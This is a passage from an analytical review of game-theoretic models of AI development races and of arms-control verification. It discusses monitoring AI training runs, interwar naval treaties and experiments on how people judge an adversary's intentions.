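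A more recent model, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), concerns when two states would find it in their own interest to halt work on superintelligence. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues describe one quantity in the model, σ, as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. If the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable at σ = 0.1 when the harm from losing control of the AI is at least 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. At σ = 0.2, the threshold falls to about 0.8 times.

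The description of σ is misleading, because in the equations one of the two states always succeeds. σ measures how much luck affects who wins, and it is the reciprocal of decisiveness, m, so 0.1 corresponds to m = 10 and 0.2 to m = 5. The result supports the view that less decisive races are safer, but it does not directly show how knowledge of a rival affects safety. Roussel and colleagues conjecture, following the 2013 paper, that uncertainty about who is ahead would also make a moratorium easier to sustain. Work by Emery-Xu and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this for races in which luck matters a good deal.

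### If rivals can respond to each other

In all these models, each side chooses once and can't react to what the other does, whereas real developers can speed up or slow down from month to month. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a standstill) to 1 (full speed). A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at a constant speed, g, which is slower than full speed. There is no risk while neither firm's capability is above the level that safety research has reached. Once either firm passes that level, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time, and it may become more likely as capability gets further ahead of safety research.

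The firms can *race* at full speed or *pace* themselves by advancing along the threshold at speed g. Suppose that full speed is 1, g is 0.5, and a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate of 2 while its rival's capability lowers them at a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains an extra 0.5 of capability per unit of time, which raises its profits at a net rate of 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If disasters arrive at a rate below 0.5, the extra growth is worth the risk and the firms race.

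A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, because it loses the whole benefit of its own extra capability (0.5 × 2 = 1). If the disaster rate is above 1, a firm that is ahead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does, and pacing is the only equilibrium. Between 0.5 (a 39% chance of disaster in one unit of time) and 1, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but if each expects the other to race, both will. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 0.1 and 0.2 if g is 0.9.

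This version of the model assumes that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. But companies use AI models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag during which a rival can't see a new AI model. A firm that breaks away from the agreed pace can then build a lead before the other responds. If the disaster rate is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. If the rate is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Between the two cutoffs, pacing can survive lags up to a maximum length.

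Under their formula, the less dangerous firms think the technology is, the faster they need to learn about each other's progress. With the same numbers, a constant disaster rate after a firm crosses the threshold, and a discount rate of 3 on future profits, the longest tolerable lag is 0.09 units of time at a disaster rate of 0.6, 0.27 at a rate of 0.75, and 0.61 at a rate of 0.9. In the middle case, a firm that raced in secret for that long would gain enough capability to raise its profits by about 30%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, follow their unreleased work.

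In Fudenberg and Koh's model, transparency makes the race safer when two rivals are level, the situation that looked most dangerous in the 2013 model. The main reason is that rivals learn different things in the two models. In the 2013 model, a team learns how strong its rival is and can respond only by adjusting its own precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms already know that they start level. Each then learns whether the other has sped up, and the prospect of the other doing the same in response discourages both from speeding up.

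Learning of a rival's decision sooner can make a race safer, though faster news is not always better. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop for good but learn of each other's decision only after a delay. The first to stop loses ground until the other notices. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, which it would not be if each firm saw the other's decision immediately. In the paper's numerical example, this happens once the average delay is more than 15 units of time.

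They then suppose that some rivals would never stop. Two cooperative firms, each unsure whether the other is cooperative, might stop together on a date they both expect, or one might stop first and wait for the other to follow. Detecting a stop more quickly helps a firm that stops first, because a cooperative rival follows sooner. But it makes stopping together harder, because each firm is tempted to keep racing a little longer until it confirms that the other has stopped.

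In one example, each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is the cooperative kind. The firms can stop together while the average delay is more than about 2.3 units of time, but they can stop in turn only when it is below about 0.6. Between those values, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Firms with so little trust can stop at all only because the example assumes such high danger, and with more trust the gap disappears. Still, the example suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring could make stopping together impossible before it makes stopping in turn possible.

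### If developers choose what to reveal

All of these models take what rivals know as given, but developers also choose what to disclose, and a safety disclosure can reveal progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that discovers a dangerous capability in its own system. A public warning lets defenders prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software. It also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory is far enough ahead to have found the danger, and the competitor may speed up to catch up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose from this, so they are the most likely to stay silent.

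In Ding's worked example, 18% of advanced laboratories that find a danger publish a warning, compared with 28% of less advanced ones. The competitor speeds up after 61% of warnings. With a larger reward for publishing, the shares that publish rise to 33% and 50%, but the competitor speeds up after every warning. In that case, the warnings raise the overall chance of an accident.

A confidential channel to defenders works better. With the original reward, and even if confidential reports protect somewhat less well than public ones, the competitor speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and accident risk falls more than six times as much as with public warnings alone. These figures depend on invented inputs, but the mechanism is plausible. Defenders need to know about the danger, but a public warning can also reveal to the competitor who is ahead. A laboratory can partly avoid this by choosing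 who receives the warning.

### Which facts would decide between the models

Most of these models treat the rivals as alike, though some let them differ in capability. The rivals usually have the same enmity toward each other and lose the same amount in a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race between the United States and China, also assumes two symmetric players and takes the speed of safety research as given. Relaxing the assumption of symmetry can change the outcome. In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, a leader that is comfortably ahead may pause while the laggard, seeing a chance to overtake, keeps racing. Telling the laggard that the leader has paused would do little to make such a race safer.

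*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an online experiment, gives some evidence that people behave this way. Participants ran companies in a two-player technology race, choosing safe or unsafe development each round while seeing both players' progress. Falling behind led them to make unsafe choices. This counts against the hope that laggards who can see their position will take fewer risks, at least when the race still seems open. But participants risked a setback only to their own company, and people might gamble less if they were risking a catastrophe for everyone.

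Another doubtful assumption is that everyone knows how dangerous the technology is. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, a firm that put the disaster rate at 0.3 would race, while one that put it at 1.2 would want to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh's results don't cover a race between those two. AI researchers disagree widely about the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite survey data from more than 2,700 of them, of whom between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. If two developers disagree this much, seeing each other's progress won't resolve their disagreement, though sharing evidence about the danger might.

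In these models, rivals can also work out each other's precautions. In the 2013 model, a team that knows everyone's capability can calculate how much safety each will choose, because all the teams reason in the same way from the same payoffs. A real company can't deduce how thoroughly a competitor tests its models. If it overestimates the competitor's recklessness, it may cut its own precautions needlessly. Information about safety practices could therefore help even where information about capability does harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that states know how much protection a given amount of safety work will provide, which nobody in AI can yet say with confidence.

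Decisiveness is probably the most useful thing to measure, and one way to do so is to check how often the developer with the best model in one generation still has the best model in the next. If the lead changes often, luck matters, and publicity about capabilities is likely to be safer than secrecy. But past turnover might not be a good guide to the end of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the remaining steps become clear, so openness that was safe for years could become dangerous shortly before the end.

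How long precautions take also matters. If thorough testing takes a month and the leader knows it is six months ahead, it can run the tests and stay ahead, so the knowledge does no harm. If its lead is only two weeks, knowing that may lead it to skip them. Whether two close competitors are in a race like the one in the 2013 model, or one in which each can hold the other back, then depends on how quickly a rival would notice a change of speed and whether it could respond.

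## Why monitoring can make an agreement possible or prevent it

If two rivals agree to slow a race, each must be able to notice when the other speeds up. Monitoring can make this possible, but the access that reveals cheating may also show a rival which buildings to bomb or how little ammunition an army has left. Political scientists call this conflict the *transparency–security trade-off*. It may lead a government to refuse inspectors even when it has kept all its promises. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to limiting weapons by agreement.

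### Deals that need no inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. One state can try to arm, and the other monitors it. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If an attempt fails, monitoring reveals it with probability τ before the next period. If it succeeds, the other state finds out, because the state that armed wants to use its new strength in bargaining.

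Under a deal, the watching state offers its rival a larger share of the prize for not arming. If it detects an attempt, it withdraws the offer, and both states go back to what they would have done without a deal, such as an arms race or a war. When the watching state has only unilateral monitoring, a deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the value today of 1 received next period. S is the surplus, the total the two states save by having a deal. G is how much better off the rival would be with the new weapons than under punishment. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, the expected gain from an attempt minus its cost. The left-hand side is the largest reward the watching state can offer, multiplied by the chance that an attempt ends the deal, either by succeeding or by failing and being detected.

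Suppose δ is 0.95, so a prize of 1 in every period is worth 20 in total. A conflict would leave the watching state with 13 and its rival with 3, so a deal saves 4. With new weapons, the rival would get 15 from a conflict, a gain of 12, but each attempt to build them lowers its payoff by 0.2. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the temptation is 0.95 × 0.1 × 12 − 0.2 = 0.94. The expected loss is 0.95 × 4 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 0.94 when τ is about 0.16, so monitoring must catch at least about 16% of attempts per period. If the chance of success is 20%, the temptation rises to 2.08 and monitoring must catch about 43%.

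Most attempts to cheat fail, so a cheat has to keep trying. Even with a detection rate of 16%, monitoring would have about a 60% chance of exposing a persistent cheat before it succeeded. A deal that saves less needs better monitoring, because the cheat has less to lose. If the surplus from the deal were 2 instead of 4, the required detection rate would rise from 16% to 44%.

How much monitoring an agreement needs also depends on how much a side could gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, since a few hidden bombs matter much less to a rival that has 100 of its own.

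The formula also implies that even perfect monitoring may not be enough when a technology advances quickly. In the example, once an attempt has more than about a 35% chance of success per period, a cheat would too often finish before anyone could respond. Coe and Vaynman avoid this problem by assuming that periods are short and progress within each one is small. That assumption suits battleships, which take years to build, better than a weapon with a breakout time of days.

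The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman expect that a modest rate of them would change little, but that a high rate would make deals harder to sustain, because a state has less reason to comply if it might be punished anyway.

### Deals that need inspectors

If satellites and spies can't detect enough attempts to arm, the monitored state can let inspectors in. In the model, if inspectors learned only whether the state was arming, some level of access would always make a deal possible. In practice, they may also learn things that the inspecting state could use in a war. A deal then has to meet both a *transparency requirement*, a minimum chance of detecting cheating, and a *security requirement*, a limit on the military advantage that inspections give the inspecting state.

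The maximum exists because the inspected state can always expel the inspectors and arm openly. With a 20% chance of success, this option is worth about 4.9 to it in the example. A deal has to offer it at least that much, and has to offer the inspecting state at least what it could get by attacking with the help of what its inspectors had learned. The prize can cover both only if the inspecting state's payoff from conflict stays below about 14.8. It was 13 without inspectors. Three monitoring arrangements might then compare as follows:

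| Monitoring | Attempts caught | Inspecting state's payoff from conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 13 | No deal, because too many attempts escape |
| Restricted inspections | 55% | 14 | Deal |
| Unrestricted inspections | 95% | 16 | No deal, because the inspected state is too exposed |

If the inspected state loses whatever the inspecting state gains, restricted inspections have to catch about 50% of attempts, up from 43%. The required rate rises because the inspecting state expects more from a conflict and so has less reason to be generous. If the access needed to catch that many attempts pushed the inspecting state's payoff above 14.8, no level of inspection would work.

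The underlying difficulty is a commitment problem, because the inspecting state can't bind itself not to use what it learns. This point adds to Debs and Monteiro's account, in which wars over suspected programmes happen because rivals can't see each other's investments. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could usually let its rival see its investments, and ask why it doesn't.

Coe and Vaynman's answer implies that refusing inspectors is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks. They note in an appendix that, without a deal, the state in their model keeps inspectors out only to protect its position in a conflict, even though everyone already knows it is arming. They interpret Iraq's obstruction of inspectors before 2003 similarly, as an effort to protect Saddam Hussein's regime rather than weapons it no longer had.

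How much an inspection reveals depends on what else is at the site. Plants that make bomb material are few, large and slow, and civilian firms may run them. Turning the material into a bomb is quick, small-scale work that resembles ordinary explosives testing and could take place on many military bases. A ban on that work would therefore need more intrusive inspections, at sites with more secrets. The appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm and both inspect. Either state can then block an agreement if the inspections would expose too much of its military.

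### Battleships and bombers between the world wars

The great powers limited their largest warships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930. The Washington treaty (FCDO 1924) allowed Britain to build two new battleships of at most 35,000 tons each. Governments had to tell each other the tonnage and main dimensions of new ships, but nobody had a right to board and measure them.

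Coe and Vaynman attribute this to how easily outsiders could see a battleship. Shipyards took years to build one, mostly in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty thought it would soon hear "from one source or another" if a rival began building one. It expected spies to miss small breaches of the tonnage limit, but accepted this because it thought such breaches hardly mattered.

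Pyke (2016) finds in *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* that American assessments of Japan's industry and strategic position between the wars were highly accurate, but that assessments of its tactics and technology were flawed. Secret designs could still leak. In 1936, as the treaty limits were about to lapse, an American attaché in Tokyo warned of Japanese plans for ships as large as 55,000 tons, according to the naval history site NavWeaps.

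Governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but reached no agreement. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have monitored such limits, as they had in Germany after the First World War, and both the British and the French thought those inspections had worked.

Britain refused to accept similar inspections at home because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The navy minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to defend France against a German attack, and an inspection might have shown the French how little Britain could do to keep that promise. American officials feared that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines.

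### What the historical cases can prove

The interwar record fits the model well, but battleships differed from aircraft in other ways. Few countries could afford battleships, so fewer governments had to agree. Coe and Vaynman do consider one rival explanation, that states wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones, but they find little sign of this in the records. Governments never agreed on which weapons were offensive, and each described the ones it relied on most as defensive.

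Private documents are the best evidence that officials really worried about the trade-off. In a secret 1951 estimate, the CIA wrote that more frequent and thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would raise the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". Its analysts also compared how much each side would learn. They were not writing for the Soviet Union or the public, so they had no need to invent a concern about secrecy.

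It is harder to tell how often the trade-off was decisive. Coe and Vaynman chose negotiations that covered different periods, weapons and kinds of state, rather than choosing them at random. The arms races they study account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented.

The evidence for how severe the trade-off was in these cases also comes partly from what negotiators said, which makes the theory harder to test. Before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, for instance, Soviet leaders stopped seeing inspections as a grave military risk after concluding that their generals had exaggerated it. A change in leaders' beliefs can apparently turn a severe trade-off into a mild one, so politics may explain some of what the theory attributes to secrecy. The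 cases show that fear of exposure can block an agreement, but not that it is the usual reason agreements fail.

### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

Daley draws on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who trace much of the problem to two properties of a technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how developers build it, where they put it and how fast they can convert it. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely if distinguishability is low, and they are more likely to see something valuable that is unrelated to the agreement if integration is high.

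The combinations lead to different kinds of agreement:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits that satellites could check, later with inspections | Warships and aircraft: outside monitoring, or inspections with tight restrictions |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

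States accept inspectors in nuclear plants partly because inspectors learn little from a reactor about the rest of a country's armed forces. But inspectors in a drone factory might learn how the country makes its other military drones, as well as the trade secrets of its civilian industry.

Vaynman and Volpe examine 29 cases drawn from 24 technologies, counting some technologies more than once because they changed over time. Five cases combine many uses with military applications that are hard to recognise. The only agreement among these five is the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors. The pattern is suggestive, but five cases are few, and the researchers knew the outcomes when they classified the technologies. Drones and cyber weapons are also recent and useful, so governments may simply not want to give them up.

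Vaynman and Volpe explain one important case differently from Coe and Vaynman. In 1964 the United States proposed a missile freeze with extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. By 1972 the two could agree on limits without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence had already located the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962, but could not tell space rockets from weapons because both used the same boosters and launch sites. The Soviet Union later put its missiles in silos, which made the difference visible from above. Both explanations may be partly right, but Vaynman and Volpe's suggests that states can sometimes make limits easier to check by changing where and how they deploy a weapon.

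They expect efforts to control military AI to fail, because the difference between a military system and a civilian one may lie deep in its code, and both kinds will be everywhere. Daley is less pessimistic about limits on large training runs, because the chip clusters they need are large and visible, even if the clusters have both military and civilian uses. To check that a run stayed under a compute threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how fast the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis and where the bottlenecks are.

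### Why better sensors can make agreement harder

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that whether new sensors ease the problem depends on where they operate. Satellites can watch a country without its permission, so using them to check a treaty exposes nothing new. They are also getting smaller and cheaper. By April 2021, nearly 1,000 nanosatellites, which typically weigh between 1 and 10 kg, were working, and private companies and universities owned about 80% of them. A government can publish pictures from these companies and universities as proof of a violation without revealing what its own spy satellites can see.

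A device inside the monitored country raises the question of *demonstrable control*, the ability to limit what the device collects and prove that the limit holds. A host can choose an inspector's route and confiscate the notes afterwards, but can't stop the inspector from looking around or find out what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera is easier to limit because both sides can agree on its resolution and line of sight. Old equipment may be better than new for this purpose because both sides know what it can do.

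Drones do badly on this test because they can change course in flight, and a state that wanted to prove its drones would stay on the agreed route might have to reveal how their software works. Vaynman therefore expects drones to be more useful for spying than for agreed inspections.

AI causes a similar difficulty even if it is never used at the inspected site. A government used to have a fair idea of which facts it needed to hide. But if its rival's software can combine thousands of harmless-looking details with data from other sources, the government no longer knows which details are dangerous to reveal. Vaynman concludes that small satellites will make agreements more likely and AI will make them less likely.

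These are forecasts, and some effects could be the opposite. For example, faster analysis of satellite images could let a state detect violations without sending inspectors. New technology can also help a state conceal its activities. If the technology hides violations, the other side will demand more access, but if it hides only secrets unrelated to the agreement, the state can allow more access with less risk of exposing them.

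### Who decides how much monitoring is enough

In Coe and Vaynman's model, both sides can calculate how much monitoring they need, but real governments argue about it, both internally and with each other. Gallagher (1990) contends in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* that this argument is political and that technical facts alone do not settle it. Scientists can estimate how likely a sensor is to miss a small explosion, but whether a government accepts that risk depends on how much it wants the treaty, how much harm it thinks a violation would do and what it fears will happen without an agreement.

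Gallagher finds that negotiators agree on verification when the most influential people on each side want a treaty and think that workable monitoring will not cost too much. She gives two reasons for failure: adversaries design monitoring in ways that add to the pressure to cheat or spy, and people who don't want limits block them by pointing to the real difficulties of verification.

American policy in the 1980s provides some support for this. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* records that the Reagan administration replaced the previous decade's requirement of "adequate" verification with the stricter test of "effective" verification, which put more emphasis on on-site inspection. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, examined the 1982–1990 talks on verifying two treaties that limited nuclear tests, and concluded that the talks showed how people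 can misuse technical arguments to promote a political agenda.

The administration also said that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. A book from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI quotes an analysis which found that many of the officials who made this argument opposed any such ban in principle. But according to the book, most arms control proposals do raise genuine verification problems.

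Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks and doves mainly disagree about how likely the other side is to cheat and how much damage it could do. If monitoring revealed no secrets, a government could settle the argument by demanding enough monitoring to satisfy its most suspicious members. In their view, these domestic disputes are hard to settle because monitoring does reveal secrets, so the other side will not accept that much of it.

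This answer works for hawks who would support a treaty if they trusted the monitoring, but not for people who would oppose the treaty anyway, since they can raise their demands whenever the other side meets them. An example in the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's paper supports both views. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame. The proposals were political theatre, as Gallagher's account would predict, but they depended on American officials' own fear of exposure.

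One way to tell a sincere demand for verification from a tactical one is to ask in advance what evidence would satisfy it. The usual American standard, the Baker–Nitze test, requires timely warning of militarily significant violations. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* notes that the test's margin for error depends on the context, and is quite small for efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Applying the test therefore requires judging how much a particular violation would matter in a war, which needs military planners as much as sensor experts.

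### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that in AI these difficulties will make one another worse. A country that fears espionage restricts the data it provides. Its rival is then less sure that the country is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better AI analysis could speed up the cycle because, while it helps monitors find violations, it also helps them extract secrets from the data they receive.

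His test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Even reports that contain only totals could reveal more as they accumulate. A year of them might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing infrastructure is. Since the other side can store the reports, the monitored country also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from them.

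The loop is plausible, but Daley does not show that it must keep growing. In the worked example, better analysis could raise the inspecting state's payoff from conflict above 14.8, which would rule out inspections. It could also raise the share of attempts that satellites catch from 20% to above 43%, which would make inspections unnecessary. For AI, the outcome depends on whether analysis improves faster at detecting forbidden runs from outside or at extracting secrets from the data inspectors collect, and nobody has measured this.

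### Checking compliance without exposing secrets

A neutral inspectorate could in principle remove the trade-off by looking at everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. For this to work, the monitored state has to believe that the inspectorate will not leak, and the other side has to believe that it will report cheating. American intelligence reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq, so confidence that inspectors will not leak may be hard to restore.

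Under *managed access*, inspectors enter on agreed terms that limit where they go and what they see. This is safer for the host, but it leaves places where the host could hide a violation. Coe and Vaynman's example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Critics saw this as a loophole. Coe and Vaynman answer that Iran might have found a deal that included the bases too dangerous, because access to them could have helped the United States choose targets, and that imperfect monitoring may still be enough to deter cheating.

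Inspectors can sometimes use equipment to check whether a weapon is banned without learning much else about it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the INF Treaty used neutron readings to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside, without seeing the design of either. This worked because the missiles carried different warheads, which gave off different radiation. The paper argues that no comparable measurement exists for AI that would reveal a harmful system before it does damage.

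Cryptographers have a more general tool, the *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An AI developer might use one to prove that a training run stayed below a threshold while keeping its methods secret. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), which is about checking the outputs of AI systems, notes that short proofs have known limitations for some computations that consult an outside source, even when nobody needs privacy. A proof about one run also cannot show that no other run took place elsewhere.

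Daley proposes that designers of AI agreements aim for *filterability*. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A single report might be harmless, so designers would have to test what leaks through many reports together and in combination with other data. He cites work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but notes that this does not show a whole system could withstand a hostile state. Filtering also can't limit what a rival learns from its own spies and satellites. Fewer or vaguer reports would leak less, but a forbidden run would take longer to detect.

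Daley suggests that experts from both sides test the monitoring equipment together before their governments commit to positions, so that opponents find it harder to invent new doubts each time an agreement comes close. The experts would agree beforehand on which methods of cheating to try, and publish how much uncertainty remained.

States can also reduce the need for access by making themselves easier to observe from outside. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that nuclear treaties from SALT I, signed in 1972, to New START, signed in 2010, forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring. A more drastic option is to ban the civilian version of a technology along with the military one. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, so that they would not have had to distinguish lorry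 factories from tank factories. They did not, presumably because they wanted lorries for civilian use. Similarly, if every large training run were banned, inspectors would not have to judge what each run was for, but the ban would also stop runs meant for medicine, science and ordinary commerce.

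## Experiments and archives on how people judge an adversary's intentions

Most formal models assume that governments revise their beliefs correctly when they learn something new about a rival. Researchers have tested this assumption with surveys, games played for money and government archives. People usually respond to evidence in the direction the models predict, but they respond more weakly and rely more on their earlier beliefs.

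### How Chinese and American citizens see each other

In a security dilemma, a state that arms out of fear fails to realise that its rival sees its arming as a threat. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested for this failure in a survey experiment with members of the public in China and the United States, and found evidence of it, especially among Chinese respondents.

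In this experiment, imagining how things look to the other side, which is a popular remedy, changed the policies that people preferred, often towards escalation. One plausible reason is that people who already think a rival is hostile come up with more reasons to expect an attack when they imagine the rival's point of view.

Other studies of perspective-taking give mixed results. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a reanalysis of survey and experimental data from the two countries, found that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. Little of that reduction came from people changing their minds about the security dilemma, and nationalism consistently predicted hawkish views. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Americans considered the view of India's or China's leader before saying whether the United States should accept treaty limits on carbon emissions or tactical nuclear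 weapons. This mainly changed the views of independents and moderate Republicans, perhaps because Democrats already tended to favour cooperation. Abbe (2026), who reviewed behavioural research on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, warns that perspective-taking has risks.

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested other ways to ease the fear through parallel survey experiments in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. Some respondents first considered a fact that theorists expect to calm people, such as the two countries' economic ties, their nuclear weapons or the difference between offensive and defensive arms. Others considered how each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts readily reduced the sense of threat. A survey prompt is a weak treatment compared with years of trade or a treaty under which inspectors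 have verified compliance, so the result mainly shows that arguments alone do not reassure people.

### Whether restraint builds trust

Actions might reassure people better than arguments. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested Kydd's theory that a peaceful state can earn trust by taking a risk that an aggressive state would avoid. The 321 players, almost all undergraduates, played two rounds in random pairs, choosing in each round whether to cooperate. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated, $0.67 for exploiting a cooperative partner, $0.33 if neither cooperated and nothing if exploited. A hostile player earned $1 for exploiting a cooperative partner and $0.67 if both cooperated. Players knew their own type and whether the probability that their partner was benign was one-third, one-half or two-thirds.

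The researchers varied the first-round stakes from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in the first round were benign, so cooperating revealed little about a player's intentions. At the highest stakes, nearly 85% were benign, but benign players cooperated less often because they had more to lose. Benign pairs therefore did best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's theory predicts.

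Kydd argued that two benign states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other at the start. Benign pairs in the laboratory did much worse than this theory predicts. When the odds of a benign partner were one-third, 60–80% of these pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. Starting with more trust helped considerably. Two peaceful governments with a long history of suspicion might therefore fail to reach an agreement even if one of them makes a well-chosen concession.

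### Why costly threats convince less than they should

Threats pose a similar problem, because a rival that means to fight has to distinguish itself from one that is bluffing. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, ran games in which some senders of threats had more reason to fight than others. The more resolved senders were more likely to pay for a signal, so paying was evidence of resolve. But receivers backed down equally often whether or not the sender had paid. When the threat was free, 51% of receivers backed down in the online version and 56% in a laboratory at MIT.

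The cost in those games was low, 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, later asked 1,707 American adults to judge a threat by a fictional Country X to go to war over territory. He varied how much the threat cost and when Country X paid. Respondents rated how likely Country X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely):

| How the sender pays | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
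|---|---|---|---|
| At once, with no way to recover the money | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Only if it fails to carry out the threat | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| In instalments, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| At once, but recovers the money by carrying out the threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

In the first three rows, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. Respondents could see that the sender might have paid more, so a small payment may have looked half-hearted. A high cost helped in the first two rows, but in the third its advantage over a free threat was small enough to be chance. In the last row, even a low cost helped. Quek's real example of this kind of signal is bomb shelters. They cost money now but would reduce a country's losses in a later war, so building them makes a threat to fight more believable.

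Politicians also respond to costly signals. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*. The politicians, like the public, found a threat more credible when it came with costs up front or would be costly to back down from. But they differed in how much they believed the signals, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained these differences better than their military or political experience.

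Governments usually make such judgments in groups. In a large experiment reported in *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised it less in response to new information. A rival may therefore need a stronger signal to change a committee's first impression than to change one person's.

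### Bargaining when one side is about to grow stronger

Rivals face a commitment problem as well as hidden information. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested the commitment problem by itself, in a game where both players knew each side's strength. In each period, one student proposed how to divide $1 and another accepted or refused. A refusal cost both players $0.20 and started a lottery, whose winner took the whole dollar in that period and every later one. The proposer's chance of winning was 30% in the first period and 70% afterwards.

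For half of the 72 students, the game had a 70% chance of continuing after each period, so it lasted 3.3 periods on average. A responder who refused at once could expect 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.20 = $2.13. One who waited until the second period to refuse could expect only 0.3 × 3.33 − 0.20 = $0.80, and the proposer had no reason to offer more than that. Even if the proposer offered the whole first dollar, accepting would be worth only 1 + 0.7 × 0.80 = $1.56, so the responder should refuse any first offer.

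For the other half, the chance of continuing was 30%. The future then matters so little that, by the same calculation, any offer of at least $0.73 is worth accepting. In theory, proposers should offer $0.73 and nobody should refuse.

Once the students had some practice, responders refused 63% of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51% when it was not. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is 12 percentage points instead of the predicted 100, and the statistical evidence for it is modest (p = 0.08). For offers of at least half the dollar, the refusal rates were 61% and 45%, and the evidence for a difference was stronger.

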